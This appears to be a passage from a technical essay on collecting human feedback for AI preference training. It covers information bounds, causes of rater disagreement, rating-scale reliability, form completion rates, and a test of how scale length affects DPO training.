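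The claim about extra labels is correct under the proof's assumptions. Each training label concerns its own target, drawn independently of the others. After training, the system receives one answer about a new target. A million labels from other people can improve how the system interprets that answer, but they can't add information to it. The same limit applies to an assistant that has to adapt to a new user after a single thumbs up.

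If $n$ answers about the same target are independent once the target is fixed, together they can carry up to $nC$ bits, so $nC$ replaces $C$ in the formula for the bound. The table shows the effect for flawless yes-or-no questions, each of which splits the remaining targets in half.

| Answers about the same target | Lower bound on the loss | Smallest loss possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
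| 5 | 0.40 | 0.969 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Ten well-chosen questions identify the target. If raters answer correctly with probability 0.8, each answer carries only 0.28 bits, and the bound stays above zero until the 33rd answer. More answers still overcome this limit eventually. Ordinary preference training is closer to this case, because the developer uses thousands of answers to estimate one set of values for a whole population.

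Extra answers stop helping if the questions can't separate the targets. Suppose the answer to every question on the developer's list is "yes" for 512 targets and "no" for the other 512. All the answers together then carry 1 bit, and the lower bound remains 0.8. Extra answers also stop helping when a developer needs to know how strong preferences are and flawless raters give only their order.

The paper's two-stage channel also implies that ten follow-up questions can't recover more information than the rater's judgment contains. If a rater skimmed the reply and missed an error, further questions about that first impression won't reveal it, but a careful second reading or another rater might.

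The size of the bound also depends on treating every imperfect action as a failure. Suppose the 1,024 targets are combinations of ten two-way preferences, such as formal or informal and long or short. In the example above, a reply that satisfies nine of the ten counts as completely wrong. If the loss is instead the share of preferences the reply doesn't satisfy, one answer about one preference reduces the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.45. The gain is still small, but guessing now satisfies half of the preferences on average, so the minimum loss is no longer 0.8.

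### How much communication agreement takes

A related bound concerns conversations between people and AI systems. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers $N$ agents, some human and some AI, who start with different beliefs about $M$ objectives. They exchange messages until, for each objective, every two agents' estimates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least as fast as

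$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

This holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and error-free messages.

The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), assigns each pair of agents about $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$ bits per objective and adds these up. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that is about 3.2 bits. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so agreement on five objectives would take roughly 730 bits, and agreement on 50 would take roughly 7,300. The addition is valid only if one message can't bring several pairs into agreement at once.

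The bound counts the bits that agents exchange, so a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy. The factor $N^2$ arises because every agent has to agree with every other. Raters don't usually have to agree with each other, and a developer who collects their answers centrally has one line of communication per rater. The linear growth with $M$ is more relevant, because each additional objective needs its own information. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

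Nayebi also proves an upper limit on the number of messages agents need to reach agreement. The limit grows at the same rate whether they report their exact estimates or send only "low", "medium" or "high". A long exchange of three-level messages can therefore replace an exchange of precise ones, at least for agents who interpret every message correctly and update their beliefs perfectly.

The limit is far too loose for planning how many messages to collect. Even for two agents with one objective and tolerances of 0.1, one of its terms is 1.28 million messages, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The paper also shows that the resources needed can rise very steeply when agents have limited computing power and messages contain noise, conditions closer to those of real raters.

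### Buying more answers or changing the question

Before collecting more data, a developer can work out whether to gather more answers or change the question. The developer writes down two possible scores or value vectors that would call for different decisions, then works out how often raters would give each answer in each case. If the frequencies are the same, more answers won't help and the developer has to change the question. If they differ, the developer can use the difference to calculate how many answers are needed.

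Suppose the share of raters who approve would be $p$ in one case and $q$ in the other. To tell the two apart with about a 5% chance of error either way, the developer needs roughly

$$n \approx 2.7\left(\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}+\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{p-q}\right)^2$$

independent answers. A reply 1 above the threshold gets 84% approval and a reply 2 above it gets 98%, so distinguishing them takes about 40 answers. It is reasonable to buy that many.

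Suppose the decision depends on whether a reply is 4 or 5 above the threshold. Nearly every rater approves of it in both cases. The formula is unreliable this close to unanimity, but a direct calculation shows that about 95,000 answers are needed. If the developer asks a stricter question, with a threshold 4.5 above the original, the approval rates become 31% and 69%, and about 17 answers are enough.

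The same calculation works for value vectors. If two vectors differ only in the weight they give to tact, and the two options in every pair in the dataset are equally tactful, both vectors predict the same choices. The developer then needs new pairs, because adding raters or using a finer strength scale on the old pairs won't distinguish the vectors. If the vectors rank every pair the same way and differ only in how much better they rate the preferred option, the developer should ask raters how much better it is, or have them choose between uncertain outcomes.

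Money is better spent on more answers when the existing question already separates the cases that matter and the remaining uncertainty comes from independent errors. Halving the standard error then takes four times as many answers. If a new question would give the same precision for less money, including the cost of writing and testing it, the developer should switch to it, even though the old question would eventually work.

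## Allowing for inconsistent and disagreeing raters

Suppose 100 raters judge one reply, and 50 give it a thumbs up and 50 a thumbs down. Buying another 1,000 answers would confirm the even split without explaining it. At least four things could have caused it:

- Raters are inconsistent at random. The reply lies close to everyone's threshold, and the same person might answer differently tomorrow.
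- Raters have different thresholds. They all find the reply decent, but half of them approve of anything decent and the other half approve only of excellent replies.
- Raters want different things. Half of them like the reply's formal tone and half dislike it.
- Raters have no settled preference. They don't mind either way, and they answered because the form required it.

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Collecting more answers averages out random error. Clearer labels, or a correction for each rater, address differences in where raters set the thresholds between answers. If raters' values differ, the developer has to decide whose values count or serve the groups separately. If nobody has a preference, it is best to drop or rewrite the question.

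### What repeats and an abstain option reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which of these causes a developer can separate with which data. In their model, a rater who compares replies A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, and a forced choice turns the last case into a coin toss. They prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. An even split fits all three of these populations:

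| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either reply | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same rater twice picks out the second population. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $m$ be the average answer that a rater would give over many repetitions. The variance of $m$ across raters, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement. Two answers differ with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \text{average product})$. For two different raters the average product is the square of the mean of $m$, and for one rater asked twice it is the mean of $m^2$. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

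$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If different raters disagree 40% of the time and a single rater changes their answer 15% of the time when asked again, 15 of the 40 percentage points come from inconsistency and 25 from lasting differences between people. This assumes that, for a given rater, the second answer is independent of the first. Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, so the estimate of $\tau$ will be too high.

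Repeating a question can't distinguish the first population from the third, because in both, each answer is an independent coin toss. An option to abstain can distinguish them if raters use it honestly. But according to research that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review in *Position*, people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and surveys get quite different results when they add "I don't know" as an option.

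A lasting difference between raters may still come from thresholds or from values. We can distinguish these causes only if the raters judge several of the same replies. If one rater gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 stars and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, they agree on the order and probably differ only in their thresholds. If the second rater instead gives them 4, 3 and 2 stars, a shift in thresholds can't explain the reversed order.

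Raters who disagree may have the same values but read the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, such raters can be perfectly consistent, so repeating questions won't reveal their different interpretations, but asking them to explain some of their answers might.

If enough raters judge the same comparisons, a developer can also estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and so find someone who overuses "tie". *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The method assumes that each comparison has one true answer, so a minority with different values would look unreliable.

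### Finding groups with different values

To train a separate model for each group, developers need to know what each group wants and how large it is, not just whether lasting disagreement exists. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that one comparison per user isn't enough to determine this, even with infinitely many users.

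Suppose half the users want formal replies and the other half want informal ones just as strongly. If the first group picks the more formal reply with probability $p$, the second picks it with probability $1-p$. The average is one half for every pair, however strongly the two groups care. A population indifferent to formality would produce the same average.

One choice among three replies can be enough. Suppose the formal group scores an informal, a neutral and a formal reply −2, 0 and 2, while the informal group scores them 2, 0 and −2. Extending the Bradley-Terry model to three options makes the chance of choosing a reply proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$.

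| Population | Informal | Neutral | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, scores of ±2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Two groups, scores of ±1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The more strongly a population is divided, the fewer people choose the neutral reply. If people had to pick one option from each pair, all three populations would split evenly every time.

The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires that each user's score be a weighted sum of known qualities, that choices follow the extended Bradley-Terry model, and that the replies vary enough in every quality. The replies a user sees must also be unrelated to what that user wants. A product that already shows formal replies to people who like them would break this condition.

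They also tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and the method had to find the groups and train a model for each group. When users chose between two options, the models for the two opposite groups correctly predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices. With three options, both reached 58.4%, while the third group's model fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true group labels reached 71% to 77%, so the third option recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by not knowing the groups.

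The alternative is to collect many comparisons from each user. The comparisons must differ in as many directions as there are weights to find, which is manageable for four qualities but unrealistic for a reward model with thousands of internal features.

### How reliability limits what a longer menu can add

Rater error also determines how much a developer gains from a longer menu. Reliability, written $\rho$, is the share of the variance in raters' perceptions that comes from real differences in score. In the running example, the error has a standard deviation of 1, so reliability is 0.5 if the scores' standard deviation is also 1, 0.9 if it is 3, and 0.3 if it is about 0.65.

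Let the perception be $T = w + e$, with a normal score $w$ and an independent normal error $e$. A developer who knew $T$ exactly would estimate the score, measured from its average, as $\rho T$. A menu shows only which interval $T$ fell into, so the best estimate is $\rho$ times the average perception behind that answer. If the menu keeps a share $S_k$ of the variance in $T$, the variance of this estimate is

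$$\rho^2 \, S_k \operatorname{Var}(T) = \rho \, S_k \operatorname{Var}(w),$$

because $\operatorname{Var}(w) = \rho\operatorname{Var}(T)$. The share of the score variance that one answer recovers is therefore $\rho S_k$, reliability times the share the menu keeps. With the best thresholds for each menu, this gives:

| Answers | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
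| 2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Going from two answers to five multiplies the recovered share by the same factor in every column, but with unreliable raters the gain is only 9 percentage points. Adding a second rater can then recover more than adding answer options. At reliability 0.3, thumbs-up/down ratings from two raters recover 0.32 of the variance, while one five-point rating recovers 0.28. At reliability 0.9, the two thumbs ratings recover 0.67 and the five-point rating recovers 0.83.

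Offering more answers may also make raters less reliable. Five answers are better than two unless they reduce reliability by more than about 31%, since 0.64 divided by 0.92 is 0.69. The same calculation gives a limit of 12% for going from three answers to five, and 4% for going from five to seven.

When raters already make many errors, a small increase in error is enough to cut their reliability by 31%. At a reliability of 0.9, the standard deviation of the error would have to be 2.3 times as large, but at 0.3 it would only have to rise by 28%. At 0.3, a rise of just 3% cancels the benefit of going from five answers to seven.

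Measured reliability can be near the bottom of this range. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people score pairs of replies to 100 prompts on sliders from 1 to 100. About half read the replies, and the rest heard them in a synthetic voice. A single rater's reliability was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, a difference that could be due to chance. If text ratings fit the normal model, one thumbs-up or thumbs-down answer would recover 0.15 of the variance and one five-point answer would recover 0.22.

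Averaging over $n$ raters raises reliability to

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With about nine raters per reply, reliability was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, just under the 0.75 commonly used as a standard for good reliability. Moderate reliability, 0.5 or more, required three raters for audio and four for text.

These figures count every difference between raters as error, including differences in values and in how generously people score. No participant judged the same prompt twice, so the study can't show how much of the variation would remain if the same people answered again. Nine raters give a fairly stable average, but they don't show whether the population is divided.

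### Why a longer menu can still do harm

Suppose a developer replaces thumbs up and thumbs down with four answers, splitting "up" into "good" and "excellent", and "down" into "poor" and "terrible". If raters perceive the replies as before and keep the old threshold between up and down, the developer can merge the answers to recover the thumbs data. Under these conditions the finer menu can't hurt, because any decision that was possible with thumbs is still possible, and some better ones may be too.

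*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves a general version for decisions that depend on an uncertain yes-or-no fact. The expected value of each action is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the fact is true. The best achievable value follows the highest line at each point, so it never bends downwards. More informative signals spread the decision-maker's beliefs further apart around the same average, which never lowers the average value.

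The merging argument works only if the longer menu keeps the shorter menu's thresholds. The best five-point menu drops the threshold at the centre, so its middle answer, like "about the same" in a comparison, doesn't show which side of the centre a reply is on.

The argument also assumes that raters behave the same way on both menus. This can fail for at least three reasons:

- Raters may guess. Suppose that everyone answers a thumbs question attentively, but that some answers on a five-point menu are random picks. If these make up about 14% of the answers, the five-point menu recovers no more of the variance than thumbs, whatever the reliability.
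- Thresholds may shift. A rater has to keep four boundaries in mind instead of one, and may move them during a session. If the whole set of thresholds wanders with a standard deviation of about two thirds of the spread in perceptions, while the thumbs threshold stays fixed, the advantage disappears.
- Raters may put in less effort. If choosing among more answers takes time that they would have spent reading the reply, the perception itself gets worse, and merging the answers afterwards can't repair it.

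Gans finds a similar exception for people who use information. When detail takes effort to think about, a decision-maker may do better with a compressed signal.

Raters' thresholds for declaring a winner can also change when the set of answers stays the same. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, participants scored both replies and then chose a winner or a tie. When they chose a winner, the average gap between the scores was 41.7 points for participants who read the replies and 27.9 for those who listened. The median gap for listeners was 20 points, so a developer who treated gaps of 20 points or less as ties would erase about half of the listeners' stated preferences.

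### Why low agreement can mislead

Researchers often judge a menu by how well its raters agree. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) criticise rating scales for AI-generated videos for low agreement between raters. They note that VideoScore, an earlier project that collected such ratings, reported a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 in one of its trials. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Lian and colleagues blame the boundaries between categories, where one rater may give a video a 3 and another may give it a 4.

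This explanation is plausible, but kappa falls when a menu gets longer even if the raters' perceptions don't change. Kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. The next table applies the normal model to two raters with the same reliability, using the best thresholds for each menu.

| | Thumbs | Five points |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa at reliability 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
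| Kappa at reliability 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Share of score variance recovered at reliability 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Share of score variance recovered at reliability 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The five-point scale has a lower kappa than thumbs up or down, but it recovers more of the underlying score. A kappa below 0.1 therefore indicates poor reliability, but switching those raters to thumbs up or down could raise kappa and still lose information.

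Lian and colleagues had five annotators label the same videos in two ways. Annotators agreed 77% of the time when they passed or failed single videos (kappa 0.49) and 55% of the time when they compared two (kappa 0.35). The comparisons seem to have offered at least four answers, compared with two for pass-or-fail, because the published figures imply about 30% agreement by chance, which is impossible with fewer than four answers. The larger number of answers may explain some or all of the gap, which otherwise seems to contradict the usual advice that comparing two videos is more reliable than judging one.

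Agreement can also look low because of how a developer codes the answers. Broukhim and colleagues found almost no agreement on the raw labels A, tie and B. They had varied which reply came first, so two people who preferred the same reply could give opposite letters. A developer should therefore convert each letter into the reply it stood for before measuring agreement. The participants also tended to score the second reply higher.

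### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues show that deleting inconsistent raters' answers can change the result considerably. They studied two public datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people score a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

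In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to identical replies to the same prompt. The researchers attributed 25 of these to the rater having no real preference. For example, one rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 looked like preferences made up on the spot. One person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like careless mistakes, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. The counts cover only the inconsistent cases, and the researchers assigned the causes by judging the content.

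PluriHarms compared scores for prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Only three pairs of prompts counted as equivalent, so the percentage may not hold for other wordings.

For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift in the mean from filtering, but if both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

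Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and won't average out. The scale itself could explain part of this pattern, because a person who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 has no room for a 15-point difference and will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Filtering out inconsistent raters would then favour people for being strict. The study doesn't establish which set of verdicts is better or whether filtering improves a reward model. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency in advance with a questionnaire.

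### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Errors that vary from one comparison to another can mislead a developer even if most raters choose correctly every time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that raters notice some differences easily and overlook others. The log-odds of a choice, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a reply, are then

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

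where $\Delta$ is the gap in score that a careful rater would find, $\beta$ is how much attention the difference gets, and $\eta$ is any habit that has nothing to do with quality, such as preferring the second reply. An even split can mean that the replies are equally good ($\Delta$ is near zero) or that raters missed an important difference ($\beta$ is near zero).

In one of Xing's examples, replies A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no habits. At one of the settings he considers, raters choose as follows:

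| Comparison | True gap | Attention $\beta$ | Log-odds | Better reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

All three majorities are correct, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks B first, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. When the numbers are equal, the model ranks replies by their total share of wins, which is 60% + 60% = 120% for A and 40% + 88% = 128% for B. B comes out ahead because it beats C by a wide margin, while raters overlook most of what makes A better than C. This could happen if C contains a subtle error that is hard to spot only when C is compared with A, for instance because A and C sound equally confident.

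More answers of the same kind would only make the developer surer of the wrong ranking. A more flexible reward model can't identify the right one either, since different combinations of score, attention and habit lead to identical choices. Even when low attention doesn't distort the ranking, it increases the number of answers needed. The number needed to find the better of two replies grows roughly as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$ when $\beta\Delta$ is small, so halving the attention quadruples it.

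The data generally reveal when raters pay more attention to some pairs than to others. If a single set of scores explained the choices, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero. In the example, A beats B by 0.4 in log-odds and B beats C by 2.0, so A should beat C by 2.4 and win 92% of the time, but it wins only 60%. Attention that is equally low for every pair doesn't produce such a mismatch.

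Xing looked for mismatches in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. Loops that no set of scores can represent accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess was statistically significant but small, and it became weaker when he counted ties as half a win. The excess may not come from attention, because votes about different prompts and from different people can also form loops when a leaderboard combines them.

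Attention, or something like it, varies between people. Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in closeness affected some participants' choices up to six times as much as others'. Participants also answered faster when the difference was large, whereas a single choice revealed almost nothing about its size. Response times can therefore help to separate close comparisons from ones that raters didn't examine properly.

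### Checks to run on a pilot

A pilot for estimating the information in an answer already includes some repeated ratings. A few additions make it possible to separate the causes of disagreement:

1. Give the repeated questions to other raters too. Wait as long as is practical before each repeat, and swap the positions of the two replies. Then compare how often one rater changes their mind with how often two raters disagree on the same question. With 200 independent pairs of answers of each kind and disagreement rates of 15% and 40%, the gap of 25 points has a margin of error of about 8.

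2. Offer an abstain option to a random half of the raters, with separate answers for "equally good" and "can't judge". If many use it, the forced choices from the other half probably include many coin tosses.

3. Ask some questions again in different words. If a rater's answers follow the wording, more answers to one version will only measure the effect of that wording more precisely.

4. Have all raters score a common set of replies that ranges from bad to excellent. Look first for raters who are uniformly strict or lenient, then for pairs of raters who put the replies in a different order both times they see them. Ask the second kind what they were looking for.

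5. Collect all three comparisons for some sets of three replies, and check whether the log-odds add up. With 100 answers per comparison, each log-odds figure has a standard error of at least 0.2, so only large mismatches will stand out in a single set.

6. After randomly assigning raters to menus, estimate reliability for each menu. Multiply it by the share of variance the menu keeps, and compare the products. Kappa isn't suitable for this comparison.

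7. Run the analysis with and without the least consistent raters. If the decision changes, read the affected replies before deleting anyone's answers.

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for using the first two checks. If many raters abstain, the developer should ask a better question. If few abstain but lasting disagreement is high, the developer should consider separate models for different users. If both are low, the developer should treat the disagreement as noise and average it out. The developer chooses the cutoffs.

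Applying this rule to each question separately takes a lot of data. If a question lies at least 0.2 from both cutoffs, their formula requires 3,830 repeated pairs, 15,320 ordinary answers and 240 answers with an abstain option to guarantee the right decision with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, and in their simulations the rule was reliable with 64 repeated pairs, 512 ordinary answers and 64 answers with an abstain option. Most developers can't collect even that much data for every question, so it makes sense to pool similar questions, such as all those about tone.

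AI ratings may help to decide which pairs of replies should get repeat ratings. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o models rate the same replies. Where the AI ratings of two replies were furthest apart, one person's ratings gave the same winner as the full panel's for 76% to 78% of prompts. Where the AI ratings were closest, the figure was 49% to 52%. Pairs that an AI model rates about equally are therefore good ones to examine for causes of disagreement, though this would miss any difference that people and the model both overlook.

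## Choosing how many options and qualities to offer

Multiplying an answer's reliability by the share of variance the menu keeps shows how much information the answer carries. The format also affects how many answers a designer collects, because people skip long forms and take longer to answer on fine scales. It is therefore better to choose the format that yields the most information per person asked or, for paid raters, per hour.

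### Information per person asked

Hu and colleagues multiply three quantities:

$$\text{information per person asked} = Q \times \alpha \times I.$$

$Q$ is the number of questions on the form, $\alpha$ is the share of people who complete it, and $I$ is the Fisher information in one answer. Suppose a developer shows 1,000 users a form with three like-or-dislike questions. If 29% complete it and each answer provides 0.45 units of information, the form yields 3 × 0.29 × 0.45 = 0.39 units per user, or about 390 in total. A longer form raises $Q$ and a finer scale raises $I$, but either can lower $\alpha$.

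On the MovieLens film ratings, a five-point answer carried 1.73 times as much information as a like-or-dislike answer. If the two forms are equally long, the five-point form therefore collects more information in total as long as people complete at least 58% (1/1.73) as many of them.

If the yes-or-no question is stricter, with its threshold at the cutoff, the five-point scale's advantage is only a factor of about 1.2, and losing about 18% of completed forms would cancel it.

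### How many answers a finer scale loses

There is very little data on how a form's format affects completion rates. Hu and colleagues know of no public randomised experiment that varies both the length of a form and its scale, so they assume completion rates for two cases. The table gives the resulting information per person asked, measured in like-or-dislike answers.

| Form | Completion, survey case | Information, survey case | Completion, in-product case | Information, in-product case |
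|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 like-or-dislike questions | 29.0% | 0.87 | 29.0% | 0.87 |
| 5 like-or-dislike questions | 21.9% | 1.10 | 21.9% | 1.10 |
| 3 five-point questions | 26.1% | 1.35 | 9.7% | 0.50 |
| 5 five-point questions | 18.4% | 1.59 | 7.3% | 0.63 |
| 7 five-point questions | 13.0% | 1.57 | 5.5% | 0.67 |

In the survey case, a five-point question takes 1.25 times as much work as a like-or-dislike question, and completion falls by about 13% with each unit of work. The highest rate, 29%, is the average response rate for online surveys in an industry report, and the lowest, 13%, is the average for in-app surveys in the same report. These rates are for two ways of reaching people and don't measure the effect of a scale.

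The in-product case relies on a test Netflix described in 2017, in which, according to Hu and colleagues, a thumbs prompt drew about three times as many ratings as a five-star prompt. If a five-point form gets a third as many completions as a thumbs form of the same length, and each answer carries 1.73 times as much information, the five-point form collects 1.73/3, or 58%, as much information in total.

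The Netflix figure counts ratings, and doesn't show whether the additional people answered as carefully as those who would have given stars. The additional people may also have had weaker opinions. Hu and colleagues simulated customers who answered 27% of the time when their opinion was in the middle of the scale and 73% of the time when it was two standard deviations away. The platform ignored this difference in response rates when it estimated the scores. Its decision loss rose in one setting and fell in another, so a developer can't assume that missing answers shift the result in the same direction every time.

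The assumed rates also determine the best number of questions. If each extra like-or-dislike question reduces completions by 13%, total information rises up to the seventh question and then falls. With five-point questions in the survey case, it peaks at the sixth, though the table shows almost no difference between asking five questions and asking seven. This calculation treats one person's answers as independent. But a generous rater who likes everything makes the same error on every question, so ten answers from one person can provide less information than one answer from each of ten people.

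Paid raters usually finish the form, so a finer scale mainly adds to the time the developer pays for. Earlier studies that Hu and colleagues cite compared scales by information per second. Suppose a rater needs 45 seconds to read a reply, then 5 seconds to give a thumbs answer or 10 seconds to give stars. Stars take 55 seconds instead of 50, so the developer pays 10% more for up to 73% more information. If the rater instead judges a caption that takes 2 seconds to read, stars take 12 seconds and thumbs take 7. Stars then cost 71% more, which leaves almost no gain in information per dollar. Fine scales therefore suit paid raters who read long replies, and thumbs suit users who would otherwise not answer.

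### Why information at the cutoff decides

The product of the three quantities is useful only if $I$ describes answers that can change the decision. Suppose a developer keeps every reply whose estimated score is above a cutoff $c$, and let $f$ be the share of replies per unit of score near $c$. An error of $e$ in the estimate then causes an average loss of about $fe^2/2$. The calculation is the same as for a standard that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

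With $n$ answers per reply, the average of $e^2$ is about $1/(n\,I(c))$. The decision loss per reply is therefore roughly

$$\frac{f}{2\,n\,I(c)}.$$

For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff at 1, $f$ is 0.24. In the running example, the loss is about 0.014 with 20 thumbs answers per reply and about 0.007 with 20 five-star ratings. The formula doesn't include information about very bad replies.

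Hu and colleagues prove this limit for choosing a fixed number of items, where the cutoff depends on the other items. Since $n$ is proportional to $Q \times \alpha$, the format that gives the most information per person asked also has the smallest loss in the limit. Their simplified model replaces each rating with a normal signal that carries the same information. In that model, the ranking of formats holds exactly at any budget if the platform distributes its questions optimally among the items.

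They tested the rule by simulating ratings with the five forms in the table and five assumptions about completion. They compared the decision loss under each rule with the loss from the best form for that setting.

| Rule for choosing the form | Decision loss relative to the best form |
|---|---|
| Most information per person asked | 1.00 to 1.03 |
| Most answers | 1.14 to 1.28 |
| Finest scale and longest form | 1.14 to 1.22 |
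| Shortest and simplest form | 1.58 to 1.88 |

The rule picked the best form in 67% to 82% of settings, and its mistakes made little difference because the leading forms were often nearly equal. But the simulation used the correct completion rates, and a developer with bad estimates of them would do worse.

The gain from a finer scale also depends on where the cutoff lies. A five-point rating had 2.2 to 3.2 times the information of a like-or-dislike answer when the cutoff was far above the like-or-dislike threshold, and about 1.5 times when it was close. At a ratio of 3.2, the finer scale would still collect slightly more information in total after losing two thirds of its answers, as in the Netflix test. At 1.5, losing a third of them would cancel its advantage.

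Choosing which replies to ask about can matter as much as choosing the scale. With many answers, moving from thumbs up or down to a five-point scale at a ratio of 1.73 cuts the decision loss by 42% if nobody drops out. In simulations with accurate prior estimates, Hu and colleagues cut the loss by 15% to 81% by concentrating questions on items that might be near the cutoff. On real MovieLens ratings, the same method cut the loss by 6% to 25%. Asking about the films with the most uncertain scores did no better than asking about all films equally, because many of those films were far from the top ten.

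Concentrating the questions is risky if the prior estimates are wrong. In one simulation with overconfident priors and a large budget, the loss was up to 7.7 times as high as with an even spread, because the platform never asked about good items that it had wrongly ruled out. Sending the questions in two waves can correct such mistakes. Even when the prior was right, two waves cut the loss by 38% to 54% compared with a single wave. A developer can start with a few ratings for every reply and use the rest of the budget on the replies whose rank is still uncertain.

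### A test of three scales in training

More detailed scores should produce a better-trained model, but few experiments have varied the scale and then trained on the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did so with ratings of toxicity. Its 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany each judged five replies to prompts about gender, stating on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each reply was toxic. This gave 5,475 ratings of 1,761 replies.

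The researchers used these ratings to train seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters by DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1. On average, toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point ratings, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The reduction was 22% larger with five points than with two.

Ali and colleagues created the three-point and two-point versions by converting five-point answers, so no participant saw the shorter scales. For the three-point version, they merged the two degrees of agreement and the two degrees of disagreement. For the two-point version, they also left out the neutral answers. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer discards detail after collecting it, but it can't show whether people would answer a two-point question more reliably, more quickly or more often.

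The conversion may also have changed the amount of training data. DPO needs pairs in which one reply has a better rating than the other. If all five answers were equally common, two randomly chosen ratings would differ 80% of the time. Merging the answers into three points would reduce this to 64%, and also removing neutral answers would leave only 32% of the original pairs usable. Some of the five-point scale's advantage could therefore come from having more training pairs, which a developer could also get by collecting a larger number of coarse answers.

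The reported p-values are hard to reconcile. Ali and colleagues give 0.0141 for the 0.044 difference between five points and two, and 0.0140 for the 0.017 difference between five points and three. Both p-values correspond to a difference of about 2.46 standard errors, so the standard errors must be about 0.018 and 0.007. Their formula adds the variances of the two conditions, so both p-values can be right only if the two-point estimate has at least roughly five times the variance of the five-point estimate. This is possible if results from the two-point data varied much more across models, but there could also be a misprint.

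The formula also treats the conditions as independent, although the same seven models appear in each. Comparing the scales within each model would be more suitable. Every condition also uses the same participants' answers, so the p-values don't measure how much the result would change with another group of raters.

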